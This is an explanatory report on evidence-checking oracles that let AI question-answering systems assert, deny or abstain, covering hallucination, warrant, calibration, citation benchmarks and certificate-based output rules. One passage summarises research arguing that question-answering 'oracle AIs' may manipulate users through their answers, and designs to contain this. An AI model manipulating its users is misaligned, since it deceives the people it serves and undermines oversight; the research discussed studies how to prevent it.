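# Oracles that check evidence and may abstain in AI question answering

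## What an evidence-checking oracle is

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually give a fluent answer to a factual question whether or not it has grounds for one. An evidence-checking oracle is a component that developers can add to a question-answering system to check the model's proposed answer against the available evidence. The system gives the answer only if the evidence supports it. If the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, the system declines to answer, which researchers call abstention.

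False answers of this kind are called hallucinations, which *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) defines as confident, plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted ignorance or asked for more context. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the same four researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

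Part of the explanation is how these models learn. Training first fits a model to the patterns in a huge body of text. People write dates in regular ways, so the model learns to produce a well-formed date. But a person's birthday doesn't follow from any pattern, so if the training text doesn't contain it, 364 wrong dates are as plausible to the model as the right one. Newer models recall more facts, but they still have gaps. In autumn 2026, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall and hallucination, was Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly.

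Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper mentions a common rival definition, which counts any output with no basis in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination. The two definitions differ on lucky guesses. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right birthday by chance, its answer would have been true but still baseless. An evidence-checking oracle guards against baseless answers, so it would stop lucky guesses as well as wrong ones.

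Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a widespread remedy for hallucination. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it writes its answer. Retrieval helps, but some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, aren't in any document a search could find. The oracle checks whether the answer follows from the passages, which retrieval alone does not do.

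### How the design works

The design divides the work between an answerer and an oracle. The answerer, usually a language model, takes the question and proposes a candidate answer. The system also gathers an evidence set, which consists of the documents, records, tool outputs or images that may count as support. (A RAG system gathers the evidence first, so the answerer has already read it when it proposes an answer.) The oracle then takes the question, the candidate answer and the evidence set, and assesses how well the evidence supports the answer. A claim's evidential warrant is the support that an evidence set gives it under a stated standard. The operator sets the threshold for how much warrant is enough.

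The system gives the candidate answer if the evidence supports it, denies it if the evidence supports the opposite, and abstains if the evidence supports neither.

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, distinguishes denial from abstention. In his example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Finding no proof of corruption does not by itself entitle the chatbot to answer "no". It needs grounds for the denial itself, such as an inquiry that looked into the payments and cleared them. Jülich therefore gives the system three possible outputs: a licensed assertion, a licensed denial and "Undetermined". He stresses that these mark what the system is entitled to state and leave open what is true. For high-stakes questions, he also wants every yes or no to come with a certificate, a checkable record of the grounds for it.

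Jülich's proposal is philosophical, but engineers have arrived at much the same three outputs. *CoEvo* (2026) describes a method for training a language model in multi-step causal reasoning. The method includes a component called an oracle, which checks each step the model asserts against a set of coded rules. It returns "pass" if the step is consistent with the rules, "violation" if it contradicts one, and "abstention" if the rules cannot settle the matter. Each abstention comes with a code that indicates whether the query was under-specified or outside what the rules cover. The oracle generates no reasoning of its own and cannot specify what the model should assert.

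An oracle can fail by releasing an answer that the evidence does not support (false acceptance) or by refusing a question that the evidence settles (false abstention). Either error is easy to eliminate if the other does not matter. For example, a system that always replies "I don't know" is useless, even though it never releases an unsupported answer.

### An invented example: when did the bridge open?

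Suppose someone asks such a system when a certain bridge opened. The bridge and the evidence are invented. The table shows three sets of evidence, each adding to the one before, and what an ideal oracle would return for each.

| Evidence set | Contents | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on the bridge began in 1931 and took three years. | Abstain |
| 2 | As in set 1; in addition, the mayor opened the bridge on 4 May 1935. | 1935 |
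| 3 | As in set 2; in addition, a newspaper gives the year of opening as 1936. | Abstain, because the sources conflict |

Given only set 1, an answerer may well add three to 1931 and propose 1934. The ideal oracle withholds that answer. If the answerer proposes 1934 again when set 2 is available, the oracle should deny it, because there is now evidence for a different year. With set 3, the person asking would want to know that two sources disagree, and a bare "no answer" would not tell them. It is therefore useful for an oracle to give its reason along with its verdict, as the one in *CoEvo* does.

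### Other things called oracles

In this report, an oracle is any component that takes a question, a candidate answer and evidence, and either releases the answer or abstains. A rule engine, a proof checker, a database query or a second language model can do this. Readers may see such a component called a "cognizing oracle", but that is not an established term. The word "oracle" itself already has at least three meanings in computing and AI.

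The oldest comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now known as the Turing machine, and showed that it cannot solve some problems, such as telling whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Wolfram Science's *Oracles [for universal systems]* recounts how Turing then introduced oracles, imaginary devices that give results no Turing machine could find in a finite number of steps. Theorists still use them to ask what else would become computable if a particular problem could be solved. An oracle of this sort is a black box that is right by definition, consults no evidence, and answers every instance of its problem. An evidence-checking oracle, by contrast, is ordinary software that can make mistakes, and it is used because some questions should go unanswered.

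In AI safety, an "oracle AI" is a superintelligent system that can only answer questions. One commenter on GreaterWrong's *Oracle* complained that this usage clashes with the one in computing theory. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and EA Forum's *Oracle AI* refers readers to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* and cautiously concluded that such a system would probably be safer than one that is free to act.

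These writers worry about how the answers affect the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracle AIs would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers, and that a highly intelligent one might be very good at it. *Oracle paper*, a short post that announced this work, outlines two designs to guard against this. One answers as if it expected nobody to read the answer, so it has nothing to gain from manipulation. The other limits how much information an answer can carry. Neither design checks evidence, and an evidence check would not replace either of them, because a manipulative answer can be true and well documented. An oracle AI also has a different role from an evidence-checking oracle. It produces the answers, so it is an answerer in the terms used above.

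The closest established sense of "oracle" comes from software testing. A test runs a program on some input, and the test oracle is the part of the test that decides whether the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To pass that output, the oracle needs some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. This is simple for leap years, but for most real programs nobody knows the right output in advance. Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge the output.

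Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes the test oracle or acts as one. They sorted the studies by the oracle's source of authority, meaning what one would cite to defend its verdict. This might be a written specification, an independent version of the program, or only what the model learned in training. Two oracles can look identical but have different sources of authority. In just over half of the studies, the oracle reached its verdict without any specification. Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle deserves no more trust than its source of authority, but this is a conceptual claim, and they did not measure whether oracles with weaker sources make more mistakes.

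In question answering, an evidence-checking oracle has authority because it bases its verdicts on the evidence set. Suppose the oracle is a language model that instead approves "1935" because its training text happened to mention the bridge. The verdict looks the same, but because the oracle didn't use the evidence set, a user who wants to challenge the answer has nothing to inspect.

### Abstention and safety refusal

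Chatbots also make safety refusals, declining questions because the answer could do harm, regardless of the evidence. If someone asks how much explosive it would take to bring down the bridge, the system should refuse even if engineering documents fully answer the question. For an oracle, abstention has the narrower meaning of declining because the evidence for an answer is insufficient or conflicting.

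Much of the literature uses "abstention" for both. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention in language models, defines it as refusing to answer a query and distinguishes three grounds for doing so.

A model may abstain because of the query itself, which may be ambiguous, incomplete or impossible for anyone to answer, such as a question about the fastest form of transport in 2050. Wen and colleagues also include insufficient context and knowledge conflicts in this category, so it covers both abstentions in the bridge example. A model may also abstain because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Their example is a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, about whom a model may have learned little. The remaining reason is human values, which covers requests for help with sexual exploitation and requests that treat the program as a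 person, such as "Can you promise to keep my secrets?"

The survey combines the grounds in a formula. Call the input *x* and the model's output *y*. A function *r*(*x*, *y*) gives the degree of abstention, from 0 (return the output) to 1 (abstain fully). It depends on three other functions, each of which also runs from 0 to 1:

- *a*(*x*), the degree to which the input is answerable
- *c*(*x*, *y*), the model's confidence in its output
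- *h*, the fit with human values, which designers can assess for the input alone or for input and output together

If any of the three values is 0, then *r* = 1, and if all of them are 1, then *r* = 0. In every other case, the designer's chosen rule *M*, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds, merges the three values into one decision.

The formula has no separate term for what an oracle checks. The function *a*(*x*) can reflect whether the documents in the prompt are too thin, but it doesn't depend on the candidate answer, so with evidence set 2 it has the same value for 1935 and 1934. The function *c*(*x*, *y*) does depend on the candidate, but it measures the model's confidence, which can be high when no document supports the answer and low when a document settles it, as a short biography would settle Schlingensief's occupation. Replacing *c* with an evidence check would give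 something close to the oracle described here.

The reason for declining determines what should happen next. When a system abstains because it lacks information, more documents or a clarifying question to the user can lead to an answer, so Wen and colleagues recommend treating abstention as a prompt to look for more information. More documents don't make a harmful request acceptable. Counting both kinds of refusal in a single abstention rate can therefore make a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests look cautious about facts, even if it still makes up answers to factual questions.

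*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) concludes that abstention works only when users can recognise it as a judgement about the evidence. The paper discusses AVA-AI, a RAG system for a limited subject area, used by more than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries. The system's refusals came to signal reliability because they reflected a lack of evidence for the claim rather than a lack of ability. This experience comes from one system with professional users, and people who ask a general chatbot everyday questions may interpret "I can't answer that" quite differently.

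## Evidential warrant, and how it differs from truth, confidence and citation

Whether a claim has evidential warrant depends on which evidence is considered and how strongly that evidence must support it. The statement "1935 is warranted" is therefore incomplete unless both are specified, much as "Leeds is further north" is incomplete without a place to compare it with.

Unlike warrant, truth doesn't depend on which evidence the oracle has. Suppose the bridge in the earlier example did open in 1935. Set 1 doesn't warrant that answer, because it covers only the building work. Set 2 does, because it includes the opening by the mayor. Set 3 doesn't, because it includes the newspaper's date of 1936. The answer is true in all three cases. A false answer can also be warranted. If the bridge had opened in 1936 and a clerk had typed 1935 by mistake, set 2 would warrant the wrong year, and an oracle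 that released it would still have done its job.

The standard is the hardest of the three to define. Philosophers and engineers have explained it in terms of entailment, probability, and the rules for what a speaker may assert.

### Entailment

Entailment is the strictest account of evidential warrant. An evidence set *E* entails a claim *c* if *c* is true in every possible situation where everything in *E* is true. Mathematical proofs meet this standard.

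Set 1 does not entail that the bridge opened in 1934. It more or less entails that the builders finished that year, but a finished bridge can stay closed for months. Set 2 does entail that the bridge opened in 1935, if we accept the sentence about the mayor as fact. If the evidence is only that some document contains that sentence, the entailment fails, because documents can be wrong. Anyone who uses this standard must therefore decide beforehand which sources to treat as true, and the standard guarantees a true answer only if those sources are correct.

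Set 3 causes a worse problem. It contradicts itself, because a bridge can open for the first time only once. No possible situation makes all of it true, so none makes all of it true and a given claim false. By the definition above, set 3 therefore entails that the bridge opened in 1935, in 1936 and in every other year. An oracle that relies on entailment must first check that its evidence is consistent.

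Even then, warrant differs from classical entailment because one new document can remove it. Classical entailment is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never cancels a conclusion that the earlier premises entailed.

### Probability

Real evidence seldom rules out every way of being wrong, so a looser standard is based on how probable the evidence makes the claim. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) puts this standard in a form that suits machine learning by defining ζ(*e*) as the best predictability of a claim given the evidence *e*. This is the success rate of an ideal predictor that makes perfect use of *e*. If a multiple-choice question has five equally likely options and the evidence is a blank screen, ζ(*e*) is 0.2, and a confidence of 0.9 in any option is unjustified.

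Ortiz proposes that the confidence *p* that a system reports should never exceed the warrant by more than a small tolerance ε:

*p* ≤ ζ(*e*) + ε

Nobody can read ζ(*e*) directly off a document or a video. To enforce the rule, a system would have to calculate a lower bound on ζ(*e*) and keep its confidence below that bound. Information theory gives this idea some support, since Fano's inequality relates the uncertainty that remains after seeing the evidence to the lowest error rate any predictor can achieve.

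In the bridge example, suppose 70% of comparable bridges open in the year that work ends. Given set 1, the probability of 1934 is then about 0.7. An operator with a threshold of 0.6 would release this wrong answer, while one with a threshold of 0.9 would not. But the 70% figure isn't in set 1. Probabilities nearly always depend on such background information, and someone has to decide whether it belongs to the evidence set.

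Set 2 makes 1935 almost certain, with a little room for clerical error. With set 3, the probability might fall to 0.6 if official records are somewhat more reliable than newspapers. But limited evidence with no conflict could also give 0.6, so a user couldn't tell from the number alone that two sources disagree.

The notation also causes a problem if ζ depends on the evidence alone. ζ is then high for set 2, because an ideal predictor would nearly always get the year right from that set, and the rule would permit a confident answer of "1934". To judge a particular answer, an oracle needs the probability of that answer given the evidence, *P*(*c* | *e*), which is close to zero for 1934.

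### Norms of assertion

Philosophers of language have asked when a person is entitled to state something outright. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defends the rule that one must assert a claim only if one knows it. One of his arguments concerns a person who holds one of a million lottery tickets after the draw has taken place but before the result is public. The holder can properly say that the ticket has almost certainly lost, but not that it has lost, because the holder doesn't know that. A rule that required only a high enough probability would allow the flat statement at any threshold up to 0.999999.

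An oracle can't apply Williamson's rule directly, because knowledge requires truth and the oracle has only the evidence. If a clerk's error put the wrong year into set 2, an answer of "1935" would break the rule, and the oracle couldn't detect the error from the set.

Jennifer Lackey's "Norms of Assertion" (2007) proposes a weaker rule. A speaker should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for the speaker to believe it, and at least partly for that reason. Lackey imagines a creationist schoolteacher who teaches her pupils evolution because she recognises that the evidence favours it. The teacher doesn't believe what she tells them, so on the usual view that knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know it either, yet Lackey sees nothing improper in her assertion.

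This rule suits software better because it doesn't require the speaker to believe anything, and people disagree about whether language models have beliefs. An engineer can ask whether a person with only the evidence set could reasonably believe the answer. This test gives the results one would want for the bridge. It isn't reasonable to believe 1934 given set 1, because openings are often delayed. It is reasonable to believe 1935 given set 2, even if a clerk made a mistake. It isn't reasonable to believe either year given set 3 without grounds for preferring one of the sources.

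But "reasonable" specifies no number or procedure, so engineers have to define it by something they can compute, such as an entailment check or a probability threshold.

### A right answer from memory

Now suppose the answerer receives only set 1 and answers "1935" because a text in its training data gave that date. The answer is true, and the model may even be reliable, in that 95% of the opening dates it gives are correct. But set 1 doesn't entail 1935, doesn't make it more probable than 1934, and wouldn't lead a reasonable reader to believe it. Set 1 therefore doesn't warrant the answer on any of these accounts, and the oracle should withhold it.

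*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of justification. A belief has reliabilist justification if it comes from a process that is usually right, and reflective justification if the believer also has access to good reasons for it. Hila argues that language models offer only the reliabilist kind, because they pass on information whose basis other people have already established. The answer "1935", given from memory, has reliabilist justification at best.

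An operator who has measured the model's accuracy on similar questions could count that record as evidence. If the model is right 95% of the time on such questions, its answer of 1935 is probable. But that is a different evidence set from set 1, and it gives the user little to inspect. It is better to use the model's memory as a lead. The system can search for a document that gives 1935 and, if it finds one, release the answer based on that document.

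### Confidence when there is less evidence

The same case shows that confidence differs from warrant. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the answerer reports 95% confidence in "1935" and is right 95% of the time when it reports that confidence, it is perfectly calibrated at that level, but set 1 still doesn't support the answer.

Ortiz tested whether a model's confidence falls when its evidence shrinks. The test gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions from NExT-QA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short videos. The questions were split evenly among causes, the order of events and simple description. For each question, the model received up to 18 still frames from the video, chose one of five options and reported its confidence from 0 to 1. The system abstained whenever the confidence was below a threshold. Ortiz then repeated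 the test with 6 frames per video.

With 18 frames, confidence was a useful guide to whether an answer was correct. At a confidence threshold of zero, the system answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.71 lowered the error rate to 9.4%, but it also lowered coverage, the share of questions answered, to 63.7%.

With 6 frames, the median confidence was 0.9, the same as before. When asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down, the model given 18 frames correctly chose "hold the dog with its paws", with a confidence of 1.00. Given 6, it chose "change hand" and still reported 0.70. Ortiz also measured the probability that the model assigns internally to its preferred answer letter, which doesn't rely on the model's own report. The average rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876, when the number of frames fell. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence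 does not track the evidence available to it.

For the self-reported figures, that conclusion is too strong. Ortiz acknowledges that removing two-thirds of the frames does not necessarily remove two-thirds of the relevant information, since a few stills may be enough to answer many questions. The results suggest they often were. Without a threshold, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points, from 76.4% to 72.6%, and average confidence fell by almost as much, from 0.818 to 0.786. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 9.0% with 18 frames and 8.8% with 6, so the model's stated confidence remained about as accurate as before. The median is a poor measure of change here because the model mostly reported a few round numbers, such as 0.7 and 0.9.

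The internal probabilities give Ortiz better support. In one variant, all 6 frames came from the first half of the video, so later events were missing. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of the preferred letter fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The descriptive questions showed a similar pattern, though the numbers are small. At the threshold of 0.71, the system answered 81 of the 100 questions with either number of frames, but its wrong answers rose from about 6 to about 11.

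The experiment did not test the proposed rule. Ortiz did not estimate ζ(*e*) for any video, calculate a lower bound on it, or make the system keep its confidence below such a bound. The results therefore don't establish whether any particular answer exceeded its warrant or whether enforcing the rule would prevent errors. They also come from one dataset and one model, which was already old when the paper appeared in January 2026.

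### Citations to real sources

Citations seem to be a more direct guide to the evidence than a model's confidence. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable models' citations are. The benchmark contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must support its factual claims with citations.

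For every topic except programming, an automated judge picks out individual claims and looks up the source cited for each, reading the full text where it can. It checks whether the source exists and the model has described it correctly (the reference check), and whether the source supports the claim (the content check). In one example, a citation passed the reference check but failed the content check. The model had cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

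Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if it fails either check. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate therefore gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. The table shows the results for research questions, as percentages of the claims checked.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Real source, unsupported claim |
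|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), no web search | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |

Web search removed most of the false references. It barely reduced GPT-5.2's share of claims in the last column, which a reader who only clicks the link would miss, but it halved Opus 4.5's share.

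The difference between the two models may have more to do with what they cited than with how carefully they read. Claude cited more encyclopaedia articles and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so they may have cited papers after seeing only a summary.

The content figures are also less certain than the reference figures. To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content decisions, where the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An error of that size couldn't account for a content failure rate of 51.6%, but it could affect comparisons between models with similar scores. Newer models, whose failure rates may well be lower, have since replaced both of those in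 the table.

A content failure doesn't mean that the claim is false, since another source might support it. The benchmark's definition of hallucination therefore differs from a lack of warrant. Fan and colleagues treat an output as grounded if either the documents in the prompt or the knowledge the model acquired in training supports it. By that definition, "1935" from memory isn't a hallucination, even if the model has been given only set 1. But outsiders can't inspect what a model learned in training, so the benchmark requires a citation as a stand-in, and a model that remembers the right date but cites the wrong book for it fails.

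### Sources without the necessary authority

A source can be real and contain what the model attributes to it, yet still not warrant the answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, illustrate this with American appeal deadlines. A user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Answering "yes" and citing the 30-day rule would therefore be wrong for this user. The same answer and citation would have been warranted if the opponent had been a private company.

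Taranukhin and Shwartz define legal warrant as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* (such as a statute or a judgment) and a legal context *k*, including the place, court, date and stage of the proceedings. The relation holds if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is still in force, and has the legal status that the system attributes to it. A model could quote *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* accurately on abortion restrictions and still mislead its user, because the Supreme Court has since overruled that decision. It could also mislead by presenting a real dissenting opinion as the law.

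They also use seven labels instead of just "supported" and "unsupported". A source may support a claim directly, by inference, or only partially. It may also contradict the claim, discuss the topic without addressing the claim, or fall outside the scope of the case. The claim is unsettled if valid sources conflict or none is decisive. In the bridge example, set 1 partially supports 1934 because it supports the narrower claim that work ended then, and set 3 leaves the year of opening unsettled.

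The legal examples show that a standard needs both a threshold and rules about which sources can settle which claims. If the operator's standard ranks a city's own records above newspapers, and the sentence about the mayor comes from those records, then set 3 warrants 1935 after all. If the standard ranks the two kinds of source equally, the oracle should abstain.

This is why Taranukhin and Shwartz doubt that a general-purpose entailment checker would be enough in law. Whether a rule supports a claim depends on definitions, exceptions and the facts of the case, so the checker would need the same legal knowledge that it is supposed to verify. The choice of evidence matters too. If the evidence set contains only the 30-day rule, an oracle has little basis for withholding "30 days". The system made the mistake when it gathered the evidence, and a careful check of an incomplete set may not reveal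 it.

Taranukhin and Shwartz's proposal has little empirical support so far. They wrote three answers to each of six legal questions and labelled the 42 pairs of claims and sources in them. For each question, one answer applied a familiar default rule, one was a broad refusal, and one stated only what the law supported. All six default answers passed the checks for existence and relevance, but five failed on warrant. This shows that the labels can separate warrant from relevance. Because the answers were written to test the labels and none came from a deployed model, the exercise doesn't measure how often real systems make such mistakes. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their case would be weaker if the labels rarely changed the verdict on real systems.

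### Recommendations that stay the same

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, use the word "warrant" for questions that have no verifiable answer, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. In their sense, the warrant of a recommendation is the range of circumstances over which it has support. Take the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and suppose that a model recommends the laptop. There are four possible levels:

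- **No warrant:** the recommendation lacks support even for college students in general.
- **Conditional warrant:** it has support for college students in general, but not for some narrower group, such as engineering students.
- **Basic warrant:** it has support for every reasonable narrower group, but not for some broader or related one, such as high-school students.
- **Strong warrant:** it has support in all of these cases.

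Nobody can observe this range directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from the model's behaviour. They ask the model the same question ten more times, then reword it or swap the order of the options, then ask about narrower cases, and finally ask about broader or related ones. The stage at which the model first reverses its recommendation determines the level. They treat stability as evidence of warrant, not as its definition. Their "reliance certificate" records how the model behaved in these tests, unlike a certificate in Jülich's sense, which documents the grounds for an answer.

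Vardi and Sedoc applied the tests to seven models on 100 questions. The results differed noticeably from the models' stated confidence, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.64. One question was whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Two models reported 100% confidence in their choice, and both reversed it when asked again and when asked in different words. On a question about Spanish and Russian, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident but never changed its recommendation.

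Two results suggest that the tests measure something real. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on the questions where the model's recommendation earned a higher level. This evidence is indirect, because people and models may share the same prejudices. In a more direct test, experts assigned or checked the levels of 40 further questions in advance. The best model matched the expected level on 60% of them and the weakest on 30%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

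Warrant in this sense, like evidential warrant, comes in degrees and differs from truth and confidence, but Vardi and Sedoc's relation doesn't include an evidence set. They leave "support" undefined and ask how far it extends. A model that learned the date of the bridge in training would answer "1935" however often the question was repeated or reworded, and so would pass both tests even if it were given only set 1. Vardi and Sedoc warn that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything, and they suggest testing models on varied questions to detect this. Such a test wouldn't expose a model that is stubborn only about facts it has memorised.

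To test whether an answer depends on the evidence set, one has to change the evidence and see whether the result changes. If the sentence about the mayor is removed from set 2, the oracle should stop releasing "1935". If it still releases that answer, its approval never depended on that sentence.

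## Requiring a certificate before an answer

The person who receives an answer usually can't rerun the system with a document removed. Jülich's proposal would give that person a certificate to inspect, which auditors must be able to check and the public must be able to contest. In high-stakes domains, a system without a certificate would have to return "Undetermined", however confident the model was. Few proposals for an evidence-checking oracle are as strict, and Jülich's is detailed enough to specify the rule that determines each output.

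### Proof and refutation in constructive mathematics

Jülich bases the rule on the work of L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism in the early twentieth century. Brouwer held that a mathematical claim needs a construction to support it. Someone who claims that a number with a certain property exists must produce one. Proving that no such number exists requires showing that any supposed example would lead to a contradiction, since an unsuccessful search doesn't settle whether one exists.

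A claim may have neither a proof nor a refutation at a given time. Jülich's example is whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π. Classical logic permits the statement that it either does or doesn't, even if nobody has shown which. On the constructive reading, a proof of "A or B" has to prove A or prove B, and indicate which. Brouwer therefore objected that the classical statement treats an open question as decided.

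Jülich applies this idea only to what machines may state, but some philosophers have argued that constructive logic leaves no room for claims with neither a proof nor a refutation. On the constructive reading, a proof of "not S" is a method that would turn any proof of S into a contradiction. If S has no proof, any method seems to qualify, because there are no proofs to turn into contradictions, so "not S" follows. *Constructive Logic, Truth and Warranted Assertibility* (2001) examines arguments of this type by Shapiro, Taschek and Tennant and concludes that they fail. An oracle can also be defended on the ground that a failed search shows only that it found no certificate with the records and time it had, which is much weaker than showing that none could exist.

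### What a certificate must contain

Before the system goes into use, its operator declares what Jülich calls a deployment contract. The contract sets the range of questions the system covers, the standard of evidence, any numerical thresholds, the date of the public record, the method for checking the model's own calculations, and a limit on computing resources.

A certificate identifies the claim and presents a witness, meaning the evidence or calculation that is supposed to settle it. It also lists the assumptions, the scope, the relevant times and the origin of the material. Jülich then distinguishes three properties:

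- **Checkable:** auditors have a procedure that confirms the witness is valid and the sources are eligible under the contract.
- **Adequate:** the certificate is checkable, applies to the case in question, and comes with a way for people to contest it. An authentic committee report is inadequate if it concerns a different lease awarded by the same secretary.
- **Forcing:** the witness settles the question, for or against, under the contract's rules.

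The system may give a definite answer only if it has a certificate that is both adequate and forcing.

The contract must also state who may request a re-examination, whether they may challenge the evidence, the standard or how the standard breaks down the claim, and how a successful challenge changes the result. Operators can't choose which parts to disclose, because a certificate is inadequate if auditors can't verify a mandatory field. If the standard requires a search for contrary evidence, the certificate must include a record of that search. Jülich acknowledges that completing the search doesn't prove that no contrary evidence exists.

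Calculations and public records are open to different challenges. A citizen who doubts an estimate can ask an auditor to run the calculation again, but a challenge to a committee's authority to make a finding has to go through the legal or political procedures that gave the committee that authority.

### The output rule

For each question, the system records its certificates and checks in a trace. The output depends on whether the trace contains an adequate certificate that forces the claim, and whether it contains one that forces the opposite.

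| Certificate for the claim? | Certificate for the opposite? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Asserted |
| No | Yes | Denied |
| No | No | Undetermined |
| Yes | Yes | Undetermined |

With every "Undetermined", the system must give at least one of five reason codes:

- **U-EVIDENCE:** the eligible public evidence is missing or insufficient.
- **U-ADEQUACY:** a certificate fails one of the requirements for adequacy, or nobody can verify that it meets them. This code also applies when there is no publicly contestable way to break the claim into parts that evidence could settle.
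- **U-MODEL:** the certified numerical bounds settle neither side.
- **U-COMPUTE:** the system used up its permitted resources before it found and verified a certificate that settles the matter. One may still exist.
- **U-CONFLICT:** adequate certificates force both sides.

In the bridge example, set 1 would produce U-EVIDENCE for the claim that the bridge opened in 1934. Set 3 could produce U-CONFLICT for 1935 if the standard gives the two sources equal authority. The user can see from the code what might help. More documents could resolve the first case, but resolving the second requires a reason to prefer one source.

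Jülich contrasts this rule with the usual engineering approach, in which an operator adjusts a confidence threshold to trade errors against coverage. Under a fixed contract, the operator has nothing to adjust, and the system must abstain unless the trace supports exactly one side. Its output can still change as the public record changes, and a later finding may lead it to withdraw an assertion.

### The secretary and the oil leases

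Jülich's corruption case is loosely based on the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, in which a US cabinet member leased federal oil reserves in return for bribes. In the fictional version, a secretary named Brat Fable leases reserves on very favourable terms, and rumours spread that oil executives have given him loans and gifts. Citizens ask a chatbot whether he engaged in serious corruption.

The chatbot's declared standard divides the allegation into parts and requires support for each. Jülich compares the evidence at the start of the scandal with the evidence after a congressional committee publishes its report.

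| Required part | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Fable held the office | Authenticated records | Unchanged |
| He awarded the leases | Authenticated records | Unchanged |
| The terms favoured the companies | No valuation of the leases | Valuation evidence from subpoenaed documents and other records |
| He received the benefit | Incomplete records of the transfers | Subpoenaed transfer records |
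| The benefit was worth at least $500,000 | Between $300,000 and $800,000 | Between $760,000 and $840,000 |
| He received it in exchange for the leases | No finding by an eligible institution | The committee's finding |

The fifth row tests whether a value reaches a threshold τ. The certified interval is [ℓ, *u*], where ℓ and *u* are the lowest and highest values compatible with the evidence. If ℓ ≥ τ, the evidence shows that the value reaches the threshold. If *u* < τ, it shows that the value falls short. Otherwise the question stays open.

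At first, the interval runs from $300,000 to $800,000, so the benefit could be above or below the $500,000 threshold. A system that used only the midpoint, $550,000, would have counted the benefit as large enough. After the report, the lowest possible value is $760,000, so the benefit must exceed the threshold.

The upper bound rises from $800,000 to $840,000 between the two stages. A more precise calculation from the same records could only have narrowed the interval. Jülich explains that the committee's documents changed the evidence, so the system had to make a new valuation. Each interval is sound for the records available at the time.

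The new valuation alone wouldn't be enough, because a large gift to an official is corrupt under this standard only if he received it in exchange for a favourable lease. The committee's finding establishes the exchange, but only after someone has independently checked that the report describes an exchange involving these payments and these leases. The trace must also contain no adequate certificate for the opposite conclusion. When all these conditions are met, the output changes from "Undetermined" to "Asserted".

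A denial would be harder to certify, because the certificate must rule out every route to corruption that the standard recognises. One missing or refuted part is enough to stop the system from asserting corruption, but Fable might have received some other benefit for some other favourable act. Even if the rumoured loans and gifts were worth only $200,000, that would refute only the allegation about those transfers.

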